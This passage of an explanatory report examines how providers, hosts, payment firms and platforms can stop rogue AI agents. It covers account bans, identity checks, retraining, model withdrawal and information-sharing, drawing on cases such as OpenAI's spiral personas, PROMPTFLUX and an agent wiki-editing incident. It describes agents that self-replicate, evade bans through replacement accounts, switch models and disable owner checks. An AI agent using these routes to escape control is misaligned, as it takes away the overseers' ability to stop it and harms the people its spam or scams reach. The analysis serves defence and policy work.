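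Anthropic says it found the MiniMax campaign, the largest of the three, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods exposed the accounts linked to DeepSeek. The same signs could expose copies of a rogue agent.

The report is good evidence that bans can fail to keep up with an organised business, but it tells us little about an agent acting alone. These developers had staff, money and professional resellers. An agent that earns 63 cents a day couldn't pay for an operation like that, but it might need only one replacement account, and resellers who supply thousands could presumably sell it one. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has a reason to emphasise the scale of the campaigns.

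### Checking who the customer is

An identity check makes each new account harder to open and makes it harder for a banned customer to return. It also gives the provider someone to contact if an agent misbehaves.

After the copying campaigns, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most. Other customers may face lighter checks. The lower limits for new accounts are a milder alternative to such checks, because customers earn trust by using the service for a while instead of showing a passport.

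Criminals are already trying to get past these barriers. In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who opened accounts automatically and kept replacing them, sometimes using free trials. Its 2025 report found tools for passing identity checks on sale in criminal forums. These tools may not work as advertised, and no provider seems to have published how many fraudulent accounts its checks prevent.

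Innocent people may lose access too if they have the wrong documents, as the complaints to Meduza suggest. Others may not want to give an AI company a copy of their passport.

The check matters mainly when a rogue agent needs a new account, because its operator has already passed any check on the existing one.

### Retraining: how OpenAI suppressed the spiral personas

Bans and identity checks apply to one customer at a time, but retraining changes the model, so it affects every agent that uses the new version, including those the provider hasn't found.

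After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google DeepMind strengthened both its classifiers and the model so that Gemini would refuse to help with similar attacks, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. PROMPTFLUX always requested the latest version of its Gemini model, which kept it from breaking when Google retired an old one. This also meant that any safety training Google had added to the new version would have applied to PROMPTFLUX's requests.

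The spiral personas of 2025 are a fuller test of what a provider can do when it controls both the model and the service people use it through. OpenAI first trained its models not to support these "awakened" characters, later redirected suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally switched GPT-4o off in ChatGPT despite protests.

The personas faded, but it's hard to tell how much each measure contributed. Lopez saw a drop in posts after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, which is fairly good evidence that the model mattered. Retraining alone was less effective, since some of the seed prompts still worked on ChatGPT 5. Some people may also have lost interest for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

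OpenAI couldn't delete the prompts, and people still have them. Some users tried to move their AI companions to other models, but the copies were usually not very faithful. Because it controlled the weights, OpenAI was able to cut everyone off at once from the model that made the characters convincing, which banning a few users couldn't have done.

Switching a model off would work less well against an agent that keeps itself going by sending spam. The personas depended on GPT-4o's particular style, but almost any competent model can send spam.

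The measures also affected people who had done nothing wrong, because anyone whose conversation looked suspicious could be switched to a different model. Redirecting API customers this way would be harder, because they choose a particular model and build software around it, and an unannounced switch could break that software.

### Withdrawing a model

Retraining produces a new version, but agents can keep using the old one for as long as the provider sells it. Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated hacking challenges. Even if better training explains all of that improvement, it doesn't protect anyone from an agent still running on Mythos 5. Anthropic still listed limits for Mythos 5 on December 1, four months after the incident in AISI's test, though it offers the model only by invitation.

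Providers regularly retire models, and Anthropic has already marked Opus 4.5 for retirement, but they usually give customers time to prepare. To stop a rogue agent, a provider might have to withdraw a model within hours. Every honest customer's software that relied on the model would then fail at the same time, unless a replacement was ready.

If one account in 100,000 belongs to a rogue agent, withdrawing the model cuts off 99,999 legitimate accounts to stop one rogue account that the provider could have banned. Withdrawal makes more sense if the agents are doing serious damage from many accounts that the provider can't identify, as in Amodei's warning about a botnet.

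OpenAI's research model, which it locked away after the Hugging Face attack, was the only model withdrawn in these incidents. This was easy because the model had no customers. Withdrawing a popular model can be hard. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, it gave in to protests within days.

Withdrawing a model also leaves the agent's account open. An OpenClaw agent's model is set in its settings, so the operator, or an agent with access to those settings, can switch to another of the provider's models. To prevent that, the provider would have to ban the account as well. A determined agent could also switch to an open-weight model.

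### Hosts, payment firms and platforms

Other companies can act on parts of the agent that the model provider can't reach.

*Hosting companies* can switch off the agent's machine, and they may also know where its traffic comes from. SiliconANGLE reports that about 98.5% of the edits in the wiki incident came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft could presumably have traced them to a customer if somebody had complained. The wiki's owners could also have blocked all of Azure, but that would have shut out any honest visitors who used it.

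SiliconANGLE also reports that someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco visited the site on June 21, and that the editing stopped the next day. This makes it more likely that OpenAI stopped the agents after seeing what they were doing, although Reuters' sources said officials learned of the wiki much later. An employee may have noticed the editing without telling those officials, or the timing may be a coincidence.

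*Platforms* can remove an agent's accounts and anything it has published. GitHub helped to clear up after the agents in AISI's test, but only once AISI had stopped them. A platform that controls the device can do more. Google's Play Protect, which is on by default on most Android phones, guards against known versions of PROMPTSPY, whatever key the program has. This works well against malware with a recognisable file, but it would be harder to use against a rogue agent that runs on OpenClaw, because thousands of honest people have the same software.

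*Payment firms* can refuse to process an account's payments. Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods, which suggests that cancelling one card might sometimes stop a whole group of accounts. But a card company sees only a payment to an AI provider, which looks like any other customer's. There seems to be no public case yet of a payment firm cutting off a rogue agent on its own initiative.

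Scaffold developers can make neglected agents less likely to keep running. By default, OpenClaw now skips an agent's routine wake-ups if the agent has no way to send its owner a direct message. This would stop an agent with no listed owner, without inconveniencing ordinary users. But the software checks only that an address exists, so an agent will keep waking up even if its owner never reads the messages. Anyone who controls the settings can also turn the check off.

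### Nobody has to pass on a ban

A banned customer can go to another provider, which may not know about the ban. Some companies warn each other. OpenAI's tip about fake posts in Kenya led Anthropic to the same people, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of the copying campaigns with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats.

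All of this is voluntary, and it doesn't include a common list of banned customers. Such a list would make it much harder for an operator to restart a rogue agent elsewhere. But one company's mistake could then cut an innocent customer off from every major model, so customers would need a good way to appeal.

The main laws are about managing and reporting serious risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A customer's agent running scams or quietly copying itself would probably not count.

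SB 53 and the EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed do not appear to require providers to check ordinary customers' identities or tell other companies about a ban. A provider that finds a rogue agent could therefore close the agent's account without warning other companies and still comply with both.
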